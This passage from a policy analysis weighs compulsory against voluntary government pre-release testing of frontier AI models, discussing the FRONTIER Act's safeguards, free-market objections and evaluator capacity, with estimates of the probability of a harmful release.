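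An agreement among developers to delay releases until a government institute has tested their models would be fragile. One strong developer outside it could put the others at a disadvantage while they waited, and Chinese developers have little reason to join. Companies that agree with their competitors to delay products may also break competition law, so they would probably want the government's permission first. They would also have to agree on a time limit for testing, because a slow institute could otherwise hold up the whole industry.

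### Objections to stronger rules

A law can require a test without specifying its contents, and leave evaluators to update the questions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process (The Straits Times). He is right that a law listing particular tests would age badly, since some hacking benchmarks that were difficult in 2024 are now easy. The FRONTIER Act would provide for updates by having the Commerce Department review its rules for safety frameworks every year, and revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

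His objection is stronger against fixed thresholds. The department would have to review the FRONTIER Act's computing and spending thresholds only every two years, and open-weight rivals could match a leading model well before the next review. A threshold that evaluators set by capability would stay current longer, but someone would have to measure a model's capability to know whether the law covered it.

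Free-market critics worry more about secret government control. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argued that the hidden framework could become as prescriptive as licensing and leave room for favouritism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan). Their complaint applies at least as much to the existing voluntary review as to a compulsory one. Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified, but wants the government to publish its evaluation criteria and its definition of a covered model.

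Congress could meet most of Londoño's complaint by writing a statute, as he suggested. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would need to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a final order against a model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The letter that shut down Fable 5 included none of these protections for Anthropic. The bill might not prevent a repeat, because it limits only federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, and the government might use export controls for another reason.

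Thierer's worry about burdens has no complete answer. The American AI Security Act would come close to licensing, since a launch would usually depend on following the NSA's recommendations. Its deadline limits the delay. OpenAI's proposal avoids the problem by leaving the release decision with the developer, but a careless developer could then ignore a bad result. Londoño was warmer about the Joint Commitment, calling it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

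The most serious practical objection to compulsory testing is limited capacity. Governments are known to have had access before launch to four of the twelve releases examined between June and October 2026, so a compulsory rule could have tripled their work. According to Vedomosti, the bill that Obernolte hopes to pass would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. The summary of the FRONTIER Act does not include that money, so he may have meant an earlier draft.

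In the original example, where the test missed one harmful system in five, making all five developers take part cut the probability of a bad release from 22.6 to 14.9 per cent. Overworked evaluators might miss more, but compulsory testing would still be better than voluntary testing until they missed about 31 per cent of harmful systems.

An institute that left many models untested would do much worse. Suppose its test were perfect, but each developer's system had only a one-half chance of being tested, and developers who were not selected could not volunteer. The probability of a bad release would be 33.9 per cent, three times as high as in the voluntary programme. The institute would have to test about six systems in seven to match that programme. It could test fewer if it chose the riskiest models well, but it would need information about unreleased models to do so. A government without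 the staff to test nearly every covered model should therefore keep the threshold high and leave voluntary testing open to all developers below it.
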